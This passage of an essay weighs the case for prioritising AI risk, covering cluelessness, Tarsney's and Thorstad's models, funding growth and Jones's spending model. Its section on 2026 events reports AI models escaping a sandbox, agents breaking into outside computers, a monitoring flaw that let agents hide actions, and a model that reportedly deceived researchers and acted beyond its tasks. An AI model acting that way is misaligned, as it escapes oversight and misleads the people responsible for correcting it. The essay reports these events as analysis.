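One response is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. If *p* could reasonably be anywhere from 40% to 60%, the action is worth anything from −0.2*V* to 0.2*V*, and multiplying the stakes by a million only widens the range. Andreas Mogensen argued in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) that under one plausible decision rule for such cases, we can't say that giving to a malaria charity is better than giving to one that grants the wishes of seriously ill children.

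This conclusion is hard to accept. In the comments on *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, a forum post about the paper, one reader objects that similar reasoning would leave him clueless about his own interests, yet he won't wander blindly into the road outside his hotel. He is right that complexity alone doesn't make us clueless. But he has overwhelming evidence that walking blindly into a road is dangerous, with almost none to the contrary, and people who ignore that evidence learn of their mistake at once. Very little of our evidence about the year 3000 is so one-sided or so quickly tested.

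The limits of simple cluelessness are also unclear. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a discussion note, argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cluelessness fails and that the problem is worse than she thinks. Disregarding consequences would not solve the problem because, as Greaves points out, they count for something in any plausible moral theory.

People who work on AI can judge some goals better than others. Few of them doubt that human extinction would be bad, but it is often hard to tell whether a particular law or research project makes it less likely. Someone who hopes to shape the values of a future civilisation has to be right about which values are good as well as how to promote them.

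### How long an effect survives

Tarsney asks whether the effects of acting now fade too quickly to matter, leaving aside ranges of probability. He compares spending $1 million on public health in poor countries, which he credits with 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it to reduce the risk that humanity dies out within the next 1,000 years. For the second option, he counts only the benefits that come after those 1,000 years.

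If the donation saves humanity, its effect lasts until some other event makes it irrelevant. That could be a later catastrophe that destroys civilisation anyway. It could also be an event that would have replaced a lost humanity, such as the evolution of another intelligent species or the arrival of aliens. Tarsney calls both kinds "exogenous nullifying events". If they happen at a constant average rate of *r* a year, the chance that none has happened after *t* years is *e*^(−*rt*). The expected value of the donation is then:

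*d* × ∫ *v*(*t*) *e*^(−*rt*) d*t*

Here *d* is how much the donation raises the probability that humanity survives the first 1,000 years, and *v*(*t*) is the value of having a civilisation in year *t* after that. The sum runs until the universe, or the Earth, can no longer support life.

Tarsney deliberately chooses a low figure for *d*. He thinks that if everyone worked only on humanity's survival for 1,000 years, they could surely raise its probability by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so *d* is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

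If people never leave the solar system and life on Earth stays about as valuable as it is now, *v* is constant at 6 billion years of healthy life per year, or 600,000 times the total benefit of the public health donation. The formula then comes to roughly 600,000 × 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ / *r*, which exceeds 1 only if *r* is below 0.000000012, so nullifying events would have to be more than 80 million years apart on average. Tarsney considers this extremely demanding.

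The result is very different if people settle other stars. Tarsney supposes that they start in 1,000 years, spread at a tenth of the speed of light, and support an average of 300 million people per star. The number of stars they reach grows with the cube of time, though more slowly once they have left the Milky Way. The donation to reduce extinction risk is then the better choice if *r* is below about 0.000135, or one event every 7,400 years.

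| Nullifying events | Value if people settle space | Value if they stay near Earth |
|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 years | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| One per 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| One per 100,000 years | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| One per million years | 47 million | 0.01 |
| One per 100 million years | 450 billion | 1.2 |

The values are multiples of what the public health donation achieves. In parts of the settlement column, making events ten times rarer multiplies the value by 10,000, because people have ten times as long to spread in each of three dimensions and ten times as long to enjoy the result. Nobody knows *r* even to within a factor of 1,000.

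These results are also sensitive to *d*. If $1 million could improve the odds by one in ten billion, and the solar system came to hold 100 times today's value, the donation would be the better option even without interstellar travel, as long as nullifying events were more than about 170 years apart.

### Small chances of enormous payoffs

Tarsney thinks it is a mistake to pick a single value for each unknown. Someone who maximises expected value should average over all the possibilities, and the average can be huge even if most of them favour public health. He proposes some minimum probabilities that he considers cautious:

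- one in 1,000 that people will settle space at all, if they survive the next 1,000 years;
- one in 1,000 that, if they do, nullifying events will happen no more than once per million years;
- one in 100 that they will travel at 80% of the speed of light or faster;
- one in a million that each star will support an average of 10²⁵ happy lives at a time, as simulated minds running on computers that use most of its energy.

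With these figures, the donation to reduce extinction risk is worth at least 160 billion times as much as the one to public health. But nearly all of this comes from the case where the first, second and fourth possibilities all hold, which has a probability of one in a trillion. The donation also has only about a one in 50 trillion chance of making any difference to survival. An anonymous reviewer suggested that the probability of the most extravagant scenarios might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney finds this overconfident, but he admits that the choice is partly subjective.

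Philosophers call a willingness to stake everything on such tiny chances fanaticism. Tarsney thinks it is reasonable to worry that the case for longtermism depends on it, though how much depends on your other beliefs. If you think that $1 million buys a one-in-ten-million improvement in the odds of survival and that a stable, spacefaring future is more likely than not, you might have to ignore all chances below about one in 100 million for public health to be the better use of the money. Tarsney concludes that the challenge is serious but not fatal.

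His model accounts better for the chance that the donation's effects fade than for the chance that they are harmful. He assumes that the donation raises the odds of survival because humanity's whole effort over 1,000 years would. But even if that effort would help on average, a particular million dollars could still do harm. If the people spending it are only 55% likely to raise the odds, and would otherwise lower them by the same amount, the donation is worth a tenth as much. That hardly matters for the largest figures in the table, but it would reverse the result for one event per 10,000 years, where 3.3 becomes 0.33.

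Survival might also be worth less than the model assumes. Tarsney raises the possibility that civilisations wander between good and terrible institutions, so that the good and bad periods nearly cancel out. He doubts they would balance so closely, but thinks the worry deserves investigation.

Among long-term projects, *r* is probably higher for reforms to institutions or values than for efforts to prevent extinction. A later government can repeal a good law, or pass one that an earlier government rejected, but nobody can easily undo extinction. Lock-in by AI would lower *r* for values too, which is one reason people who expect lock-in think values matter so much.

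### Thorstad's objection

In *Existential Risk Pessimism and the Time of Perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that believing the risk of extinction is high weakens the case for giving overwhelming priority to reducing it.

In his simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk. Suppose the risk is 20%. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last about five centuries, counting this one. Removing this century's risk would raise the chance of surviving it from 80% to 100%, which is worth 0.2 × 5*v*, or *v*. If the risk were 1% per century, survivors could expect 100 centuries, and removing this century's risk would be worth 0.01 × 100*v*, which is again *v*. So under any constant risk, making this century perfectly safe is worth exactly as much as one century of human existence, which is a great deal but not astronomical.

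The figure is much larger if we live in a "time of perils", with high risk now and low risk soon afterwards. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 more centuries if it survives this one, and removing this century's risk is worth 200*v*. People who argue that reducing existential risk is enormously valuable therefore have to explain why the risk will fall so far and stay low for so long.

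Thorstad finds the usual explanations weak. A common one is that people will spread out across space. Tarsney, who cites Thorstad on this point, notes that settling space would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes but much less, if at all, from engineered diseases or hostile AI. New risks may also keep appearing, since most of the ones that worry people today were unimaginable 100 years ago.

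Defenders can reply that they don't have to be sure that the risk will fall. Even if there is only a one-in-ten chance that it will fall to 0.1%, removing this century's risk is worth about 21*v* on average (0.1 × 200*v* + 0.9 × *v*). Tarsney uses the same kind of averaging, but a one-in-ten chance is hardly small enough to make the argument fanatical. If the chance were one in a million, the average would be very close to Thorstad's figure.

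Some people also argue that AI could itself end the time of perils, because machines far more capable than people could detect plagues and prevent wars if they were on our side. This is a more specific reason to expect risk to fall than a general hope that humanity will grow wiser. But it makes the case for AI safety work depend on a second bold prediction, that AI will bring nearly permanent security as well as danger.

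Thorstad's argument leaves a large part of the case for preventing catastrophes intact. A disaster that killed everyone would kill the 8 billion people alive now, and their deaths would be no less bad if humanity were going to die out in 500 years anyway. But someone who accepts his argument should compare work on AI on roughly equal terms with other ways of helping people.

### When worrying about AI may have sped it up

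The early history of OpenAI shows how hard it is to judge whether an action will help or harm, even over ten years. In 2014 Elon Musk warned that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December as a non-profit, partly to make advanced AI safe. In 2021 a group who had left OpenAI, many of them worried about safety, started Anthropic. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google hurried to respond, and all three companies have competed intensely since.

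Altman suggested in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about AI for two decades, might have done more than anyone else to speed it up. He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped the AI company DeepMind find funding, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

Safety research may have had a similar effect. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, including several safety researchers, published a way to train AI systems by asking people which of two behaviours they prefer. The method was a step towards making AI do what people want, but it also helped turn language models that rambled into assistants that millions of people would pay for.

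On one reading, this is a disaster by the standards of the people who were worried about AI. They feared a reckless race, yet they helped to found two of the leading competitors, train those companies' staff and make their products useful. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI warned of a competitive race that left too little time for safety, and within five years it was in one.

On the other reading, the race would have happened anyway. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014 and published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and computing power was getting cheaper every year. Without people who worried about safety, the leading companies might have started a little later and had no safety teams. An earlier start may even have been safer, because progress might have been more sudden if nobody had tried to build large models until chips were far more powerful.

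The people who joined these companies to make AI safer have produced real results, such as published methods for testing models and examining their inner workings. But OpenAI's founders hoped to make AI development less dangerous than it would be under Google, and nobody can show that they did. It is easier to argue that they sped up AI development than that doing so was bad. This closely resembles the standard examples of complex cluelessness, except that the people involved were experts acting in their own field, and the timescale was years.

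### Acting early or waiting

Waiting might make it easier to foresee the long-run effects of acting on AI. In his interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel imagined someone in ancient Greece who has noticed that certain eels give electric shocks. Even if he is very clever, he probably can't influence how people will build power grids in the 1800s and 1900s. Garfinkel found it almost as hard to see how someone in the 1950s or 1960s could have foreseeably influenced what governments and companies like Google would decide about AI decades later. If the most important changes are still far off, the technology and the institutions around it may look nothing like today's, and we may not yet have the right concepts for discussing them.

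Garfinkel also saw a case for starting early. Fewer people think about distant problems, so each person may have more influence. Those who start early can also frame an issue before it becomes politicised and people have interests to protect. This only helps if they frame it well, and an early mistake could become the standard view.

Garfinkel was less impressed by the claim that AI is too far away to worry about. The computer scientist Andrew Ng has made this claim by comparing worries about AI to worries about overpopulation on Mars. Garfinkel answered in 2018 that nobody could be very confident about the timing, and that it would be hard to put the chance of major developments within 30 years below about 1%. Ng's comparison is less convincing now that researchers can run experiments on systems that hold conversations and write software.

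In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord argued that the best time to work on a risk depends on the kind of work. Research on the details of a particular danger is usually better done late, when people can see what the danger looks like. Ord called the handicap of early researchers "nearsightedness". Setting a field's direction is better done early, because it is easier before the field has built up momentum. Learning skills and recruiting people are also better done early, because they help in every year that follows. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so a hundred people in the final year can't replace ten people over ten years.

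Ord therefore recommended spending the next decade mainly on direction, skills and growth, and more of the following decades on the dangers themselves. That decade is now over, so anyone following his schedule would be shifting towards specific dangers. If AGI is only a few years away, investments in people also have much less time to produce results.

### Whether this is the most influential time

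William MacAskill developed the case for waiting further in a 2019 essay on whether we live at the most influential time in history, and later in a paper on the "hinge of history". He called a time influential if spending resources directly then does more good than saving them for later. Someone who invested $1,000 at 5% a year above inflation, for example, would leave about $130,000 after a century. If people then will be as well placed to influence the future as she is, she should save.

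MacAskill first argued that if humanity lasts a million years, or 10,000 centuries, then before looking at the evidence we should give this century about a one-in-10,000 chance of being the most influential. It would take extraordinary evidence to make that likely, and he thought plausible stories about AI were not nearly enough. He also argued that our ability to influence the future has been increasing, because we know more than our ancestors did. A medieval philanthropist who wanted to help the distant future would have been badly wrong about what it needed, and we may look just as ignorant to our descendants.

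Ord replied that early centuries should be considered more likely to be decisive than later ones, because humanity can go extinct or lock in its values only once. Suppose each century has a 1% chance of settling the future if no earlier century has done so. The first century then has a 1% chance of being decisive, but the hundredth has only a 0.37% chance, because an earlier century will probably have settled the future already. On these assumptions, the starting odds are one in 100 instead of one in 10,000, and ordinary evidence can change them substantially.

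Holden Karnofsky has argued that our time is strange on any view. If the world economy kept growing at 2% a year for another 8,200 years, it would have to produce more than today's entire output for every atom in the galaxy, so growth as fast as ours can last for only a small part of a long future. This is evidence that we live in an unusual period, but periods of fast growth aren't necessarily easy to steer. Someone in England in 1780 would have found it hard to steer the Industrial Revolution.

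Someone could have good reason to act now even if this is not the most influential century. Now only has to be a better time to act than the period when she could realistically use her savings, which may be the next 50 years rather than the next million. War, theft or a change of heart among her trustees could also ruin a fund long before the best opportunity came.

MacAskill has more recently estimated that about a third of the variance in the value of the future will disappear this century, which fits better with acting soon. If he is right, at most two other centuries could remove as much of the variance. The estimate doesn't undermine his argument about knowledge, because people can live at a decisive time without understanding it.

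### What later AI could do for us

Waiting is also more attractive if AI will soon be a better researcher than any person. On this view, we should work only on alignment, which means making sure that AI systems have the aims we want. If alignment fails, other preparations won't matter, and if it succeeds, superintelligent advisers can solve everything else.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, accept part of this argument. If AI will soon transform the search for new drugs, for example, someone who looks for them by hand today will mostly affect the few years before it does. They also expect advanced nanotechnology to arrive late enough that most of the work on it can wait. But they give several reasons why other problems can't:

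- **Some problems come first.** A group could use AI that is only moderately advanced to seize a country. The superintelligence that arrives later would then belong to the group, so nobody else could ask it to restore the balance of power.
- **Some decisions take years.** Governments negotiate treaties slowly, and presidents and chief executives often serve for several years. Whoever is in office when AI takes off will probably make the main decisions.
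- **Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win.** The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of a vastly richer world to a 20% chance of controlling all of it. Once one of them is ahead, it has little reason to share.
- **Some early rules last.** The main treaty on outer space has hardly changed in nearly 60 years, and countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons.

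People can also affect how soon AI advice becomes useful, and to whom. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American and British civil servants working in sensitive areas can't easily use the best publicly available models. Removing such obstacles in advance might matter a lot if events start to move ten times faster, a speed at which the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

The argument about agreements is the strongest, because it depends least on predicting the future. Before they know who will win, both sides can see reasons to share, although neither yet has a good way to hold the winner to its promise. The argument about who is in office is weaker. MacAskill and Moorhouse want to empower responsible leaders, but people disagree bitterly about who those are, and the founders of OpenAI were trying to do much the same thing.

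MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that someone in 1925 who tried hard to foresee the following century would have missed many of its greatest challenges. This is partly why they favour general improvements in decision-making, such as AI tools that check facts and make forecasts, which could help even with problems nobody has thought of. Supporting such tools is less risky than backing a particular outcome. But a government that forecasts better can also suppress its opponents better, so the value of the tools still depends on who gets them and what those people want.

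## How much difference work on AI can make today

Alignment research, treaties between rivals and better tools for making decisions might all improve how AI turns out. Someone choosing a job or a charity also needs to know how much one more person or dollar would add, which depends heavily on who is already doing the work.

### People and money in the field

In 2018, Garfinkel thought there were "probably fewer than a hundred people in the world" working on AI safety or governance with a focus on the very long run. 80,000 Hours now estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from AGI. It cites a 2025 count of 1,100, but thinks this may be too low because the count includes only organisations that call their work AI safety. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) reports that about 500 full-time staff do non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, and that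 their number has been growing by about 30% a year.

80,000 Hours points out that the Nature Conservancy, one of many environmental organisations, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and that the World Health Organisation has over 8,000. But the figure for AI would be much higher if it included every engineer who makes a commercial AI system follow its instructions more reliably.

Funding has grown even faster than staff. The best public tally is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform that also makes grants. Its figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, and $250 million comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

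The total for 2026 is very rough. Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another, and Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general. By 1 November, Manifund could identify about $530 million in grants from Coefficient, including one spread over two years. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its grants for making society more resilient to AI. Estimates also changed a lot during the year. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lowered its estimate for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, from $350 million in an earlier edition to $200 million in November. Still, even half of the total would be well above the 2025 figure.

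This money may not keep coming. The Next Web reports that Coefficient described one recent increase as a one-off surge rather than a new baseline.

### What growth does to the next worker's value

If each doubling of a field solves the same share of its problem, the value of one more worker is inversely proportional to the number already there. Growth from 100 people in 2018 to 3,000 would then cut that value to a thirtieth, or to an eleventh using the lower count of 1,100. The field is still growing, and at 30% a year it will more than double in the three years someone might spend retraining to join it.

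Someone who was persuaded to prioritize AI in 2018 because hardly anyone worked on it should therefore find that reason much weaker now. For the overall case to be as strong as it was, other changes would have to make up the difference.

AGI now looks closer than it did in 2018. If you gave a 10% chance then that the most important decisions about AI would come during the next 15 years, and you now give a 50% chance, work that has its effect in that period is five times as valuable for that reason. This would offset only part of a thirtyfold fall in value, leaving the work a sixth as valuable as before.

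There are also more decisions to influence. In 2018, Garfinkel was hesitant to recommend any substantive AI policy to governments and mostly wanted them to build expertise and talk more with companies. By late 2026, governments were writing rules and companies were hiring auditors, so someone who can test a model or draft a standard can find somebody who needs that work done this year. That could easily make such a person's work more than five times as valuable, though it may make no difference for someone without those skills.

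More money can also make people more valuable. Divided among the 3,000 people in the field, $1.85 billion is about $600,000 each, which suggests that at least some funders have more money than good projects to fund. In September 2026 Coefficient invited founders to start new AI safety organisations, offering from $200,000 to more than $200 million. A good founder may therefore be more valuable now than in 2018, even though the field is far larger.

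An ordinary donor is in the opposite position, because a gift of the same size is now a much smaller share of total funding. She might still find gaps, such as in research on corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. One fund for this research gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. Most of the rejected applicants may have been weak, but a donor who can judge them could do a lot with a small sum. Money independent of AI companies may also be scarcer than money in general. Few people would want critics of OpenAI to rely on a foundation that owns part of it. Astralis, a foundation that funds AI governance in Europe and Asia, takes nothing from major AI companies or their employees.

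### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved release

A larger field achieves little if companies and governments ignore it. Events in 2026 provide some evidence on whether they do, most of it from OpenAI.

In August, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). In September, another model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

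OpenAI would probably have paused even if nobody had campaigned for AI safety. Its agents had just broken into other organisations' computers, so it had to consider lawsuits, regulators and customers, and any sensible lawyer might have told it to stop. The pauses show that a leading company can halt training without collapsing, which some people doubted, but they lasted only a few weeks, and a delay that short is worth little in itself.

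How people used the time may matter more. OpenAI cut off the models' internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. One flaw, in the widely used data-compression tool Brotli, could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February without realising it was dangerous, but had not released a new version. They would presumably have released one eventually, so OpenAI's discovery mainly brought the fix forward.

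The clearest contribution by outsiders came from METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, which reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. They found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched everything that affected its production safeguards, though the reviewers had not verified this. In this case, a few people with the right skills changed something specific. OpenAI's own staff might have found the same weaknesses later, but a gap in monitoring could do a lot of damage in the months before somebody else noticed it.

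OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but did not release it. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes reports that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done.

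On 17 November, less than two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that this was days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading and while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. So the tests changed a decision worth a great deal of money, but only for a short time. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the earlier model back, because businesses don't want to buy a model that ignores their instructions. A harder case would be a model that customers loved and only the safety team wanted to stop.

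### Laws and promises

Laws will probably last longer than a company's decision about one model. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the European Union's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can demand information, test a model, restrict it or withdraw it from the European market, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

These powers might easily not have existed. The Commission's original proposal, in 2021, had no rules specifically for general-purpose models. Legislators added them after such models became prominent, and in late 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy pushed for companies to regulate themselves instead. People who argued for binding rules then had a real chance of affecting the result. The powers will probably last for years, because changing them requires new legislation, but they will have little effect if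 the Commission is reluctant to use them against American companies.

Illinois adopted an audit law for AI developers in 2026. Other states had already begun to regulate advanced AI, so Illinois was partly following a trend. But California's 2025 law makes large developers publish their safety plans without requiring an outside audit, so it's more likely that advocates helped bring about the Illinois audit requirement. Congress could override the Illinois law, which makes it less secure than the European rules.

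AI companies can easily drop voluntary promises. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do. It removed that commitment in February 2026, and no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The pledge lasted less than two and a half years, even at a company founded largely by people who worried about safety. Whoever persuaded Anthropic to make it may have improved the company's testing in the meantime, but they did not secure a pause that would hold when it became expensive.

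The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September, has the same weakness. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. The accord is one page long, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee review the results.

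CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies agreed on dates for the accord on 3 December. The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December and have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. They also "will aim to" have the board committees meet by then. OpenAI had let outsiders inspect its systems before the accord, so the agreement may change more at companies that had not. An auditor whom the company chooses, pays and can dismiss is a weak check. But somebody has to decide what the minimum standards contain, and people who understand the subject could make them considerably better or worse during the next two months.

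American authorities can also act without a new law. Baker Botts reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies and is expected to compel testimony, while a government task force considers how existing liability law applies to them. This pressure followed a series of break-ins by AI agents, and it might fade if a few years pass without more incidents.

People have influenced AI companies and governments, mostly after something went wrong and mostly for a short time. Short-lived results are less of a problem if AGI is near, because a rule would then have to last only a few years to affect the most important decisions.

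### A case that counts only people now alive

Some people would give AI priority without putting any weight on future generations. The economist Charles Jones gives the most developed calculation for this view in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). US officials value preventing one death at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. Jones multiplies this by a 1% chance that AI kills everyone and gets $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per person. If the danger lies within the next 20 years, paying that sum in instalments over that period would take 5% or more of GDP each year.

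That is the most it could be worth paying to remove the whole risk. How much to spend in practice depends on what the spending achieves, so Jones builds a model in which a country devotes a share *s* of its GDP to safety every year for ten years. The remaining risk is then:

δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)^(10*s*)]

He sets δ₀, the risk with no spending, at 1%. He sets φ, the largest share of that risk that spending could remove, at a half. He also sets ξ at a half, which is the fraction of this removable part that would disappear if the country spent an entire year's GDP on it. With these inputs, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. In 10 million simulations with varying inputs, the best amount averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% of GDP in about two thirds of them and zero in a third.

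The first of these answers is higher than its inputs justify. Spending 15.8% of average consumption ($56,000 a year) for ten years costs about $88,000 a person, but reducing the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. The model appears to count the safety gained from ten years of spending but the consumption lost in only one. The last column below uses Jones's inputs, including his adjustments for age and discounting, but counts the consumption lost in all ten years. The best amount to spend is zero where even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety.

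| Assumption | Jones's best share of GDP | Value of the first dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | $0.42 |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | $0.21 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% | $0.85 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | $0.17 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% | $0.14 |
| A year's GDP removes four fifths of it | 12.5% | $0.98 |
| Future people count to a modest extent | 29.5% | $1.55 |

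The same accounting affects the simulations. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones repeats that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases, but the model in the March 2025 draft doesn't support this claim.

With the other inputs unchanged, the risk would have to exceed about 2.4% for any spending to be worthwhile. The median AI researcher in the AI Impacts survey gave at least a 5% chance of extinction or a comparable disaster. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that 80,000 Hours cites, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% on average, while forecasters with strong track records put it at 0.38%. Two of these figures are above 2.4% and one is below, but all three cover a longer period than Jones's ten years, so they can't settle whether the risk is high enough.

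The most sensitive assumption is how much spending on safety reduces risk, which nobody has measured. Jones's baseline implies that the first $3 billion or so, about 0.01% of American GDP, would remove less than a ten-thousandth of the removable risk. If the most useful projects are funded first, the early billions should do far more than that.

A simpler calculation doesn't use the model. Valuing the lives of about 340 million Americans at $10 million each gives $3.4 quadrillion, so spending $2 billion is worthwhile for the United States if it reduces the chance of them all dying by more than about one in 1.7 million. That threshold is low enough that someone who puts the risk at 0.38% could still support the spending, as long as the money goes to people who know how to reduce the risk and doesn't make things worse. There is a strong case for spending billions even without longtermism, but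 justifying hundreds of billions would take evidence that nobody has yet.

Donors need a larger reduction in risk than governments do to justify the same spending, because they can save lives for much less than $10 million each. If a good malaria charity saves a life for roughly $5,000, then $2 billion would save 400,000 people. To save as many lives in expectation, $2 billion spent on preventing extinction would have to reduce the chance of all 8 billion people dying by one in 20,000. That is possible, but far from obvious. This is the comparison that matters for a donor who cares equally about everyone now alive.

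### Nuclear war and pandemics

Garfinkel thought the value of working on nuclear war had a clearer lower limit. Nuclear war has almost happened before, and scientists at least partly understand its effects on the climate. He also thought it would be hard to be more than 99% sure that people would eventually recover from one. If the chance of such a war this century is 10%, for example, the chance of permanent ruin from one is at least 0.1%.

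This is a lower limit on what is at stake, but it doesn't show that another arms-control analyst would make war less likely. Governments may ignore her as they have ignored many others. There is a similar gap in the evidence on pandemics. History shows how often natural ones occur, but the ones that might end civilisation would probably be engineered, and there is no historical record of those.

There is still no comparable limit for AI. The break-ins of 2026 don't provide one, because nobody can calculate the chance of extinction by counting break-ins. But participants in the 2022 tournament, including the forecasters who put the risk from AI below half a percent, were more concerned about AI than about any other existential risk they considered. If those estimates are anywhere near right, the stakes for AI are at least as high as for the older dangers.

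Neglect is a weaker reason to choose AI than it once was. Philanthropists now spend far more on AI safety than on nuclear security, which receives tens of millions of dollars a year from them and has lost one of its largest funders, the MacArthur Foundation. Governments spend a great deal on nuclear weapons work, but much of it goes into building and maintaining the weapons. A donor with no special knowledge of AI might therefore do more good by supporting a small group that works on nuclear risk. Someone who could run a team of machine-learning researchers should probably still choose AI.

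People don't always have to choose between working on AI and working on other problems. A system that detects new diseases early is useful whether a virus comes from an animal, a laboratory accident or a terrorist with an AI assistant. The OpenAI Foundation includes protection against biological threats in its AI programme. A biologist who stays in her field can reduce one of the main risks from AI, and her work keeps most of its value even if the rest of the argument about AI turns out to be wrong.

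### Planning for AI without working on it

Many people who shouldn't work on AI should still take it into account. A father in 1806 couldn't have stopped the power loom, but he would have helped his son by not apprenticing him to a handloom weaver. For that, he only needed to predict how the change would affect one trade, though even that was hard.

The size of the change is a much better argument for planning around AI than for trying to influence it, because planning doesn't require leverage. Suppose a foundation can fund clinics that will treat patients next year or a training scheme that will produce doctors in 2046. If it sees a 40% chance that machines will do those doctors' work by then, the scheme loses 40% of its expected value and the clinics lose almost nothing. The foundation can move some money to the clinics and keep working in health. 80,000 Hours thinks a 10% chance of rapid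 transformation is enough to justify preparing for it, which seems right for cheap adjustments like this one.

When Coefficient invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, it now gives its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that its funding of AI policy stays independent of the companies' profits. Manifund reports that these investments could reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, though nobody knows what the shares will be worth. The foundation, which hands out bed nets, therefore has to think about when to sell the shares and how many nets it can safely promise if AI companies lose half their value.

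### When the reasons change but the conclusion doesn't

Garfinkel's warning about justification drift is more relevant now than when he gave it. He knew technical researchers who had once feared a sudden jump in one system's abilities and later defended the same concern with arguments that didn't need a jump. He was worried about motivated reasoning. AI is fun to talk about, he said, and a surprising answer to the question of what matters most, so people may want the case for it to be true. Outsiders were unlikely to correct them, because sceptical researchers rarely explained in detail where they disagreed and non-experts worried about sounding ignorant.

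The reasons for giving AI priority have also changed. Garfinkel's case in 2018 relied heavily on the field's extraordinary neglect. The field is now at least ten times larger, but 80,000 Hours still ranks AI first, and its argument depends heavily on how soon and how fast AI could transform society. This shift may be a reasonable response to the evidence, because AI has changed more since 2018 than nuclear weapons or malaria have. For example, language models now write most of the software at some companies.

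If AI deserved priority partly because few people worked on it, the field's growth should lower that priority. If someone can't say how much less she would recommend the field now that thousands of people work in it, neglect was probably never one of her real reasons. She could also decide in advance what would change her mind. For example, if funders spend $2 billion a year until 2029 and nobody can point to a company that made a costly decision differently as a result, that should count heavily against spending more.

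The case for prioritizing AI is harder to judge now that thousands of people's incomes depend on AI being the most important problem, which was true of almost nobody in 2018. Garfinkel advised anyone examining the case to ask people who worry about AI exactly which reasons persuade them, and to help them write those reasons down. He found that the answers varied widely and that many people had meant to publish theirs but never had. Keeping a dated record of these reasons would take little effort and make it much easier to notice when someone replaces one reason with another.
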